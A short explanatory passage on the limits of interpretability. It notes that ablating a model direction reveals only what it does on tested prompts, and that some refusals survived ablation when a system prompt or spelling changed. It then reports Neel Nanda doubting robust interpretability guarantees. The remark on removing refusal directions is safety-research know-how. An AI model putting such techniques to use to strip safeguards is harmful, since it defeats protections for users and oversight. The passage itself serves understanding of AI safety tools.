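A feature explanation has a similar gap. Ablating a direction shows what it contributes to the model's responses on the tested prompts, but the model could have another mechanism that none of those prompts activate. This is a practical concern for refusal, because some refusals persisted after ablation when researchers added a system prompt or changed the spelling. Looking inside a model can suggest where to search for other mechanisms, but a failed search may only mean that the tools missed them.

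Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. A post about the interview, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as doubting that researchers could ever give the "robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".
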